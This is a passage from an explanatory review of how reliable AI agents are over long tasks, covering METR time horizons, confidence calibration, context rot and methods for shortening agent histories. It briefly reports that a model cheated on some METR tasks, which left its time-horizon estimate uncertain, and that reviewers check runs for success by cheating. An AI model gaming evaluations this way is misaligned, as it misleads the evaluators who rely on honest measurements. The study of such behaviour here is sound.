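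Good evidence supports the practical warning that cutting an agent's history can make it less reliable, but the broader conclusion needs more support. Compression removed information as well as shortening the prompt, so the harm from losing information may have outweighed any benefit from a shorter prompt. The experiment also used only 32 short instructions, a small prompt by current standards, so it could hardly detect problems that appear only in very long prompts.

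#### A projection that does not follow

The paper then uses a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 to project success rates for well-known benchmarks: 0.42 for tasks of 8 steps, 0.30 for 30 steps and 0.24 for 100 steps. But $0.61^8$ is about 0.02, and $0.61^{100}$ is practically zero. No other constant reliability would produce the series, because 0.42 at 8 steps requires a per-step reliability of 0.90, while 0.24 at 100 steps requires 0.986.

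Averaging might explain the figures. If Mittal calculated a curve for each model and task and then averaged them, the most reliable combinations would keep the average up at long horizons, as the easy tasks did in the earlier example. But the published explanation applies the geometric law to the mean reliability, which does not give these numbers.

The choice of models also limits what the study can show about current agents. Most of the models are small, and the larger ones, such as Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, are old. About a fifth of all trajectories contained a reply the software could not read as a valid action, and such failures may be weak evidence about newer models trained to use tools. Mittal's advice to measure reliability on one's own tasks, at the length that matters, does not depend on these models being representative.

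### Measuring difficulty in human time

Counting steps works for artificial tasks, but two agents may fix the same software bug in 10 steps and 200. Time horizons avoid this problem by using human time. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates them for leading models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where reliable times are missing, METR uses estimates.
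2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and software scores the results.
3. Reviewers check runs that may have succeeded by cheating.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

The curve has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. At $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon. It measures difficulty and not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

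METR also requires that a task not be easy to split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, Sinha and colleagues' long sums would not count as long tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Over the whole period from 2019, the doubling time was 196 days. The estimates for individual models are far less certain than these figures may suggest:

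| Model | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 | 8.5 to 55 |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the Mythos Preview figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the task set contains few very long tasks and the best models already solve most of the set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Five tasks take 16 hours or longer, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

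Cheating can affect estimates of a model's time horizon even more than the shortage of tasks. In June 2026, METR could not give a firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

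The times people take to complete tasks are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in a reanalysis of the data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore more reliable than any one model's horizon, but the analysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger contractors, which might also affect the trend.

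METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do less well when a task calls for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

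Horizons could be much shorter on untidy tasks than on tidy ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80 per cent success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. For the same models, METR's chart implied horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the longer horizons from a general index of AI capability rather than direct METR measurements, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

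Another part may come from tasks that no agent could complete, an objection that Naam also discusses. If 15 per cent of requests are impossible, an agent needs a 94 per cent success rate on the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. Under a constant failure rate, this alone cuts the 80 per cent horizon to just over a quarter of its length. The companies' figures would still measure how often the work succeeds, but they would be weaker evidence of how errors build up as tasks get longer.

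### A constant chance of failure per minute

The philosopher Toby Ord connected METR's data with the power law in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then halves with every additional horizon's length:

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This model is $r^H$ with minutes of human time in place of steps. Ord argued that it fitted METR's original data well, and that agents may therefore fail at long tasks because these contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them can fail the whole task. The model is appealing for validation because one horizon would determine all the others. An agent that succeeds half the time at 12 hours would succeed 80 per cent of the time at 3.9 hours and 99 per cent of the time at about 10 minutes.

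METR's logistic curve differs from Ord's model at high and low success rates. If both have the same 50 and 80 per cent horizons, the 99 per cent horizon is 17 minutes on the logistic curve and 10 minutes under Ord's model. For 48-hour tasks, the logistic curve predicts 16 per cent success and Ord's model predicts 6 per cent. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, which would take many more tasks to measure. They would also be very sensitive to faulty tasks, because a perfect agent could not reach 99 per cent if 2 per cent of the tasks were broken.

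Several findings are evidence against a constant failure rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks barely became harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, although a constant chance of failure per minute would make AI much more likely to fail the longer ones. Extending a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Ord himself noted that people's success on METR's tasks falls more slowly with task length than a constant rate implies, perhaps because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

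METR also found that failure depends partly on the task. Among tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, a second attempt would raise the chance of at least one success to 75 per cent. With METR's split, assuming a 50 per cent success rate on the mixed third, it rises only to 58 per cent.

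A constant rate can still summarise an agent's average results over a limited range of lengths, but it is a poor basis for predicting results on a particular task or at lengths far beyond those tested. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any general theory can predict long-horizon reliability.

### From confidence in steps to confidence in a run

An agent could also report its own confidence, which would help an evaluator decide which runs to check. Suppose it reports 95 per cent confidence in each of ten steps, all of which must be right. If each figure is the probability that the step is right given that the earlier ones were, the run has about a 60 per cent chance of success, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. This follows from the product rule and doesn't require the steps to be independent.

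If each figure instead gives a step's success rate across all runs, regardless of how the other steps went, the overall success rate depends on how often errors fall in the same runs. For example, each of ten steps might go wrong in five out of 100 runs. If all the errors fall in the same five runs, 95 runs succeed. If each step goes wrong in a different five, only 50 succeed. If the errors are independent, about 60 succeed again. The ten figures alone are therefore consistent with any overall success rate from 50 to 95 per cent. With 20 such steps, the lower limit is zero.

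Both calculations take the stated 95 per cent at face value. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of $c$ happen a fraction $c$ of the time:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c) = c$$

Evaluators usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They group runs by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 100 runs have a stated confidence of 90 per cent and 60 succeed, while another 100 have a stated confidence of 50 per cent and 50 succeed. The gaps are 30 and 0 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 15 points.

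Calibration alone does not make confidence useful. An agent that succeeds in 60 per cent of its runs and always reports 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports do not help identify the failures. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

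Small errors in confidence compound just as small errors in action do. Suppose an agent reports a 99 per cent chance of success at each step when the true chance is 98 per cent. Over 100 steps, its reports imply a 37 per cent chance of success, while the true chance is 13 per cent. An evaluator would need to check roughly 800 steps to detect the one-point difference with any assurance.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents for the probability that a whole task would succeed, before, during and after the work. The agents were overconfident at all three stages. Some predicted a 77 per cent chance of success but succeeded in 22 per cent of cases. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though the reviewer had more information. The difference was not always significant. Asking the reviewer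 to look for bugs produced the best calibration.

Other methods do more than multiply the signals from each step. *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent* (2025) weights each step's uncertainty by the agent's situation, so that doubt at an important point counts for more. This method improved AUROC by up to 20 per cent over earlier methods. AUROC measures how well a method ranks runs, so the gain does not show that runs given 80 per cent confidence succeed 80 per cent of the time.

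*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a simple model on past runs to estimate the probability of success from features of the entire trajectory, including how the language model's confidence changes between steps and how stable it is within them. The method beat the alternatives in both calibration and discrimination across eight benchmarks. A version trained on several sets of tasks also had the lowest calibration error on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks it had not been trained on.

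Learning from whole runs avoids assumptions about how errors combine, but it needs completed runs with known results, which are hard to collect in large numbers when the horizon is long. With 100 runs and a success rate of 60 per cent, the margin of error is still about 10 percentage points either way. Training on shorter runs instead is risky. If an agent has a constant per-step reliability of 0.99, it succeeds on about 82 per cent of 20-step tasks but only 37 per cent of 100-step tasks. A calibrator trained on the 20-step tasks would predict roughly 82 per cent for the 100-step tasks too, unless it accounted for length.

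## How long interaction histories affect a model

A 100-step task differs from five separate 20-step tasks because a language-model agent carries the record of its earlier steps into each new one. If every step adds 2,000 tokens to the interaction history, the prompt reaches 100,000 tokens after 50 steps. The harness sends the whole history again each time, so the model reads 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, then 6,000, and in total

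$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 2{,}000 \times \frac{50 \times 51}{2} = 2{,}550{,}000$$

Doubling the run to 100 steps roughly quadruples the total, to 10.1 million tokens.

The amount of computation grows more slowly than this, because the software that runs the model can reuse stored computations for the part of the prompt that has not changed. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, a report from NVIDIA, that when a harness replaces part of the history with a summary, the stored computations for everything after that point become invalid, so shortening a prompt does not always reduce computation. Their prototype, which reuses the computations for unchanged text after an edit, reduced the work of processing prompts by 4 to 15 per cent per request.

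Engineers call the decline in a model's performance as its input grows "context rot". Storing computations for reuse does not make a long prompt easier for the model to use. The decline has at least four possible causes: the length itself, the position of the relevant fact, distracting text, and the model's own earlier failures. All four usually worsen together as an agent's history grows, so separating their effects takes controlled experiments.

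### Position of the relevant fact

In the classic experiment, Liu, Lin and colleagues (*Lost in the Middle*, 2023) gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. They varied only that passage's position. Models did best when it came at the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20 per cent. With 20 or 30 passages, its worst results were below the 56.1 per cent it scored with no passages.

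For an agent, this would put facts learned halfway through a run most at risk, since the instructions come first and the latest observation comes last. But the models in that experiment are now very old. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from a company that works on retrieval software, tested 18 newer models with a fact at 11 different positions in a long text and found that position made no notable difference. Position did matter in another test, where models had to copy a long string of repeated words containing one odd word. They were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came near the beginning. Newer models may have largely overcome the position effect for simple lookups, but not for every task.

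### Length without distraction

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length. They put the information needed for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and filler in between. In the strictest version, they masked the filler so the model could attend only to the information and the question. The only difference from a short prompt was then the distance between them. The table shows the percentage of problems two small open models solved.

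| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no gap | Llama-3.1-8B, gap of 30,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, no gap | Mistral-7B, gap of 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Accuracy fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral even when the filler was blank space before the problem and the information stayed next to the question, so distance is not the whole explanation. Failure to find the information doesn't explain the drop either. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them was 24 points lower than with short prompts.

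Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums, 7 points on school mathematics, 1 on multiple choice and 3 on programming. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on mathematics and lost no more than 4 on any other task. The results for Claude are hard to trust because the published figures for two different tasks are identical. Its multiple-choice score of 14.6 per cent is also below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests many of its replies contained no valid choice.

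Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model recites the relevant information, then solves the problem in a new prompt containing only that recitation. On mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. The method requires the model to know which information is relevant, which is easy when a single problem is surrounded by essays but harder in the middle of a long task.

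### Distracting text

Text that almost answers a question lowers a model's accuracy more than unrelated filler does. In one of Chroma's tests, the model had to find the best writing advice that the narrator got from a college classmate. The researchers then added similar sentences as distractors, such as one about advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the text got longer. GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude models more often replied that they could not find the answer.

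An agent's history is full of entries that closely resemble the one it needs. If a supplier changes its prices on day 17, the price list from day 3 stays in the prompt and looks just like the current one.

Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about past chats, giving them either the full chat history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did significantly better with the short version. Reasoning before answering improved the results for both versions, but a gap remained. This is a realistic test of what an agent could gain from a perfect filter, but it does not isolate the effect of distraction, because the short prompts also removed the need to search for the relevant parts. Chroma has a commercial interest in retrieval, but it published its code so that others can check the results.

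### The model's own earlier attempts

Model performance can fall even in a short conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, performance fell by an average of 39 per cent compared with receiving the whole instruction at once. When models received all the pieces together in a single list, they performed at 95 per cent of the original level, so splitting the instructions had lost little information.

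Running every instruction ten times made it possible to separate two kinds of decline. Aptitude is a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile), and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16 per cent and unreliability rose by 112 per cent, leaving a typical gap of about 50 points between a good and a bad run of the same task. The models could often still do the work, but an early mistake tended to ruin the rest of the conversation. They proposed full solutions before they had all the details, then relied too heavily on those solutions.

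In a further test of how much harm the earlier turns do, the simulated user restated all the pieces in one last message. GPT-4o scored 76.6, up from 59.1 in the ordinary conversation but 14 points below the 90.9 it scored when it received the same list with no conversation before it. For GPT-4o-mini, the same gap was 18 points. The earlier turns include the user's messages as well as the model's failed attempts, so the rewritten histories of Sinha and colleagues are still the cleaner evidence that a model's own errors lead to more errors.

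Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models misread what the user wants rather than losing ability. Training can remove most of the problem, at least in small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to a gradually revealed task as they would to a complete one, and the models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-turn performance. Agents that receive full instructions at the start may suffer less from this problem, though they also make early guesses that stay in the prompt.

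### Long prompts and leading models in 2026

Leading models can now look up a simple fact in a very long prompt, but they do much worse when they have to check all of it. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models about 128,000 tokens of random strings and asked them to find five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the simplest versions of these tasks. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added decoy runs with one pair out of order, or asked for the longest sorted run instead of any run of a given length.

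The prompts were about equally long in all these versions, so the extra difficulty came from the content and the question. The models also had to answer within 16,000 output tokens and without tools. An agent that can run code would solve the task with a few lines of Python. Another test, *LongSocialBench* (2026), uses questions about long online discussions. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0 per cent, or 66.7 when told to reason first, but those averages do not separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the questions.

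### Feedback that made small models worse

The experiments so far used either irrelevant text or conversations. In *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025) tested whether a history of rewards and lessons learned helps an agent. They used MiniGrid, a set of simple worlds in which an agent moves across a grid to reach a green square. They started with a short description of the task and added more to the prompt in stages. Each figure below is the percentage of 100 attempts that reached the goal within 100 steps.

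| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, 5×5 grid | Llama 3.1 8B, 16×16 grid | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 5×5 grid | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 16×16 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 98 | 98 | 80 | 100 |
| + instruction to reason in steps | 98 | 94 | 92 | 97 |
| + results of earlier actions | 96 | 64 | 0 | 82 |
| + latest reward | 93 | 63 | 63 | 89 |
| + total reward so far | 95 | 79 | 61 | 99 |
| + the model's summary of its own policy | 33 | 0 | 88 | 69 |
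| Task description and policy summary only | 0 | 0 | 81 | 87 |

On the small grid, including rewards lowered Llama's success rate from 98 to 93 per cent, which could be chance. When the model also had to summarise its own policy and follow the summary, its success rate fell to 33 per cent, below the 44 per cent achieved by random moves. The length of the history does not seem to have caused this drop, because Llama's success rate was zero on both grids when it had the summary without the rest of the history (last row). A bad summary acts as a bad instruction repeated at every step.

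Qwen's success rate on the small grid fell to zero when the prompt included the results of earlier actions, then recovered to 88 per cent when it included every kind of feedback. On a third grid, which has a wall with a gap in it, both models did poorly from the start, and feedback mostly made their results worse.

The models in this experiment were small, with 8 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and a leading model of 2026 is unlikely to fail in an empty 5×5 grid. But the experiment is still a useful warning about summaries that a model writes for itself, which some context-management methods rely on.

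### Giving up during a long search

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a different problem, in far larger models. The team studied agents that answer hard questions by searching and reading many pages, using four open models (GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5) with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. Two of the benchmarks, BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch, use the live web, and BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents. An agent could take up to 100 turns, and the team generally repeated each experiment five times.

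A judge model sorted the runs by how they ended. The agent could give up, answer while admitting doubt, answer confidently, or run out of turns or space without answering. The judge agreed with human experts on 98.7 per cent of 300 runs. Xia and colleagues call a run an inconclusive search failure if the agent gave up or answered wrongly while admitting doubt.

These failures ended 45 to 58 per cent of runs on BrowseComp, depending on the model, 15 to 26 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus and 14 to 22 per cent on xbench-DeepSearch. On BrowseComp, the agents stopped with plenty of turns and space left, and no run ended because either had run out. They stopped early even on questions that the same model answered correctly in at least four runs out of five, so the questions were not simply too hard for them.

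To find out what led up to these failures, the team had a model label each step by whether the agent was struggling, meaning that it was making no progress or repeating failed attempts. Runs with more struggling were generally more likely to end inconclusively than other runs of similar length, and longer runs were generally more likely to do so than shorter ones with a similar share of struggling. This fits the idea that a record of failure discourages further search, but it is only a correlation, since a hard question would also produce a long run, a lot of struggling and failure.

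Xia and colleagues found that telling an agent to keep going had almost no effect. They did this up to twice per run, whenever the agent gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer. On BrowseComp, the rate of inconclusive failures went from 58.2 to 57.8 per cent for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4 to 53.0 per cent for Qwen3.5. The new instruction came at the end of a history that still contained all the failed searches.

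### Seven ways to shorten the history

Changing the history worked much better than adding to it. The team compared seven methods of context management on Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7:

- Three methods summarise the run so far. One does so when the history reaches a set length (96,000 tokens on BrowseComp-Plus and 32,000 on the other benchmarks), another every ten turns, and another when the agent has been struggling in half of its last ten turns.
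- "Discard all" deletes every tool result except the last once the history reaches the set length.
- "Keep latest" retains the last three turns in full and deletes older tool results. A variant also summarises the history when it reaches the set length.
- FoldAgent lets the main agent hand a subtask to a second agent, which works in its own context and returns only a summary.

The table averages accuracy and tool calls over the three benchmarks.

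| Method | Qwen3.5 accuracy (%) | Qwen3.5 tool calls | GLM-4.7 accuracy (%) | GLM-4.7 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 54.4 | 16.3 | 51.8 | 20.3 |
| Summary at a set length | 59.3 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.1 |
| Summary every ten turns | 60.7 | 35.4 | 58.2 | 50.1 |
| Summary when struggling | 59.3 | 34.6 | 60.3 | 44.4 |
| Discard all | 60.3 | 27.2 | 59.5 | 30.7 |
| Keep latest | 60.1 | 31.2 | 59.9 | 34.9 |
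| Keep latest, with summary | 62.9 | 33.5 | 60.2 | 34.6 |
| FoldAgent | 64.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 45.2 |

Every context-management method scored higher than leaving the history unchanged, by 4.9 to 10.5 points. Even the crudest, which deletes nearly all the tool results, raised scores by 5.9 points for Qwen3.5 and 7.7 for GLM-4.7. Every method also made the agent search more, because a shorter history contains fewer traces of failure and the agent keeps searching. Xia and colleagues therefore regard context management as a way to use more computation on a question.

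Much of that extra searching produced no answer within the 100-turn limit. When Qwen3.5 summarised its history at 32,000 tokens on BrowseComp, inconclusive failures fell from 53.4 to 2.4 per cent of runs, but accuracy rose by only 11.6 points because 38 per cent of runs ended without any answer. Summarising at 64,000 tokens left inconclusive failures at 20.2 per cent, yet accuracy was nearly the same (45.0 per cent, against 46.6 at 32,000 tokens), with 16 fewer tool calls. How often an agent gives up is therefore a poor measure of success on its own.

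The best method seems to depend on the model. FoldAgent came first of the seven methods for Qwen3.5 and last for GLM-4.7. Xia and colleagues suggest that stronger agents benefit from delegating work, while weaker ones do better with simple trimming and summaries. Results for GLM-5.0, the strongest of the three models compared, fit this suggestion. On BrowseComp it scored 44.6 per cent without management, 54.2 with "keep latest" and a summary, and 60.0 with FoldAgent. But the pattern rests on three models, and Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 were only 2.6 points apart without management. For GLM-4.7, the top five methods are within a point of each other, so cost is a better reason than accuracy to choose between them.

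### Running several searches and discarding the doubtful ones

An agent can also avoid a discouraging history by starting again. Xia and colleagues ran the unmanaged agent eight times on each question. They discarded every run in which the agent had given up or expressed doubt, unless that would have left none, and then chose one answer. The judge model identified the runs to discard without access to the correct answer.

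| How the answer was chosen | Qwen3.5, all runs (%) | Qwen3.5, confident runs (%) | GLM-4.7, all runs (%) | GLM-4.7, confident runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run with the fewest turns | 63.1 | 68.0 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| Shortest run | 65.5 | 68.8 | 63.5 | 66.7 |
| Majority vote | 64.9 | 69.4 | 64.0 | 66.6 |

Filtering added 2.6 to 4.9 points. The full procedure takes about 130 tool calls for eight runs of Qwen3.5, three times as many as one run of FoldAgent. The team also applied filtering and voting to managed agents and compared them with the unmanaged agent at equal numbers of tool calls. The best managed agent did better on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. On xbench-DeepSearch, where agents gave up less often, the unmanaged agent did as well or better.

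An evaluator could use the same filter to decide which runs to check by hand, but confident answers can still be wrong. Qwen3.5's confident answers were right 98 per cent of the time on BrowseComp-Plus, 78 per cent on BrowseComp and 69 per cent on xbench-DeepSearch. On BrowseComp-Plus, the filter also removed about a fifth of the correct answers.

### Letting the model decide what to remove

In all the summary methods above, the harness decides when to summarise. Devoto and colleagues compared a harness of this kind with one that lets the model decide. In the ordinary version, when the history fills 80 per cent of the context, the harness summarises it, keeping the instructions and the ten latest events word for word. In the other version, the model chooses a range of events and writes a summary to replace them, and the harness archives the originals so that the model can retrieve them. The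 model can also see how full its context is, and is instructed not to consider summarising before 85 per cent.

The main test has 90 questions about US government finances, which the agent answers by searching a large set of documents. Devoto and colleagues varied the context space from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 21 per cent of the questions correctly when the harness managed its history and 56 per cent when the model managed its own. Part of that gap may come from a weak baseline. The ten recent events that the harness kept can include long documents, and it deleted the oldest events if a request was still too big. The benefit of letting the model manage its history shrank as the space grew, and was small throughout on a set of machine-learning tasks that needed less context.

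Models differed widely in how they used the freedom to edit their histories. GPT-6.1 Sol typically cut its prompt to less than a third of its size, and went back to the archive after at least 19 per cent of its summaries. Kimi K3 roughly halved its prompt each time. With 32,000 tokens of space, it scored 43 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the ordinary harness, and read 41 per cent fewer tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 edited its history in only 4 per cent of tasks. When warned that space was running out, it usually finished with an answer instead of making room to continue.

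Without the instruction to wait until 85 per cent, Kimi K3 made its first summary when a 128,000-token space was 29 per cent full, compared with 84 per cent when it had the instruction. DeepSeek V4 Pro also started much earlier. With 128,000 tokens or more, both models then scored about 8 points below the ordinary harness. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 showed no comparable loss, although Opus also summarised very early. The size of the loss is uncertain because 8 points is only about seven of the 90 questions, but a loss is what one would expect if a model discarded useful evidence while it still had room for it.

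### Keeping only the best candidates

A language model that optimizes a policy also accumulates a history, but of attempts rather than steps. In prompted policy search, the model proposes the numbers that define a policy, software runs the policy, and the next prompt lists the numbers and the return. In *Privacy-Preserving Prompted Policy Search for Robotic Control*, Irshayyid, Lin and colleagues (2026) limited that list to the ten candidate policies with the highest returns. They compared this limit with keeping every candidate, using three policies for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

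| Numbers in the policy | Return with the ten best | Return with the full history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 942.75 | 950.75 | −0.84% |
| 136 | 966.58 | 966.90 | −0.03% |
| 224 | 929.19 | 932.70 | −0.38% |

For the smallest policy, the final prompt shrank from 114,000 to 22,000 characters, and the model responded in a quarter of the time. Returns fell by less than 1 per cent, but each version was run only five times and results varied widely between runs, so the true loss could be several per cent or nothing.

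Each entry in this list makes sense without the others, so deleting some is fairly safe. But a list of the ten best entries leaves out what failed, so the model could propose a bad policy twice. It also omits what happened during a run. A rival method that added whole trajectories to the prompt overflowed the context window on all three Ant policies before the model could revise anything.

### When a shorter history helps

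These results seem to conflict with Mittal's, in which success fell faster when the harness compressed the prompt. However, the studies removed different things, and a shorter prompt helped more in some tasks than in others.

| Study | What was removed | Could the model recover it? | Extra steps gained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mittal | Older turns of a short calculation | No | None | Success declined faster |
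| Xia and colleagues | Old search results and failed attempts | Often, by searching again | 1.5 to 3.2 times as many tool calls | 4.9 to 10.5 points higher |
| Devoto and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol with little space | Events the model chose | Yes, from the archive | Room to continue a task that would not fit | 35 points higher |
| Devoto and colleagues, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro summarising early | Events the model chose | Yes, but they rarely did | Little need for any, as space remained | About 8 points lower |
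| Irshayyid and colleagues | All but the ten best candidates | No | None | Less than 1% lower |

In Mittal's short account-balance problems, every earlier operation affects the answer and the number of steps is fixed, so compressing the history could do little except lose information. In a web search, by contrast, most old pages don't help, the agent can find a useful one again, and continuing for longer gives it more chances to succeed.

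Shortening an agent's history can keep it searching for longer, but a bad summary can ruin the run. Suppose each search has a 4 per cent chance of finding the answer. An agent that gives up after 16 searches succeeds 48 per cent of the time, and one that continues to 32 succeeds 73 per cent of the time. If shortening the history is what keeps the agent going, it still succeeds 66 per cent of the time when summaries ruin one run in ten. The summaries would have to ruin about a third of all runs to cancel the gain. On a task that requires exactly 32 steps, the agent gains nothing from being able to continue, and summaries that ruin one run in ten lower the success rate by a tenth.

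In a sample of runs where the harness shortens the history, an evaluator can measure how often the shortened version lacks a fact that the agent later needs and how many more steps the agent takes. In the shop, a summary can safely drop last week's weather, but if it drops a supplier's unpaid invoice, the mistake may not show up in the accounts until the end of the month.

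## How much of a run to show a model that rewrites the policy

After a run ends, an engineer who wants a language model to improve the policy can show it the whole trajectory, a few steps or only the final score. A longer extract contains more evidence, but it leaves less room for other runs and can make the prompt harder for the model to use.

Suppose the shop's owner asks a model to improve policy B and gives it only the accounts for the first ten days. These show takings of 12 a day but not the later fall to 6, so the model may well suggest raising prices further. With the accounts for all 30 days, it could see that takings fell on day 11 and look for a cause in the days before.

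### Learning context and credit horizon

Apart from background and notes on earlier attempts, the learning context at one update consists of

$$Z = \bigl(\theta,\ \{x_i,\ \tau_i^{(L)},\ f_i\}_{i=1}^{B}\bigr)$$

where $\theta$ is the current code or prompt, $x_i$ is a task, $\tau_i^{(L)}$ contains $L$ steps of the trajectory on that task, and $f_i$ is the feedback. The number $L$ is the credit horizon. The number of trajectories, $B$, is the batch size.

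The task horizon $H$, by contrast, sets how many steps count towards the result. When Nie and colleagues had a model write programs that play Pong, they gave it either one step or 400 steps per update, but scored the programs over ten episodes of 4,000 steps. Because the two horizons are separate, a short credit horizon is less dangerous than a short test. A model given ten days of accounts may propose a bad price, but testers can still reject that price after a full month's trial.

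Discounting changes the goal by making later rewards count for less. With a credit horizon of ten steps, the goal is still to maximize the total reward for the whole run, but the model gets no evidence about what happened at step 20.

The credit horizon most closely resembles truncated backpropagation through time, a method for training recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would change its error. The truncated version follows these effects back over a fixed number of steps and treats anything earlier as having no effect. A language model has no such hard limit, since it may guess from general knowledge that high prices drive customers away even if the accounts stop on day ten.

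### When a few steps are enough

A short extract can be enough if the best action over the next few steps is also the best over the whole run. Theorists use the term "effective planning window" for the number of steps one has to look ahead to find that action. In the shop, A's total first exceeds B's on day 16, so the window for that choice is 16 days.

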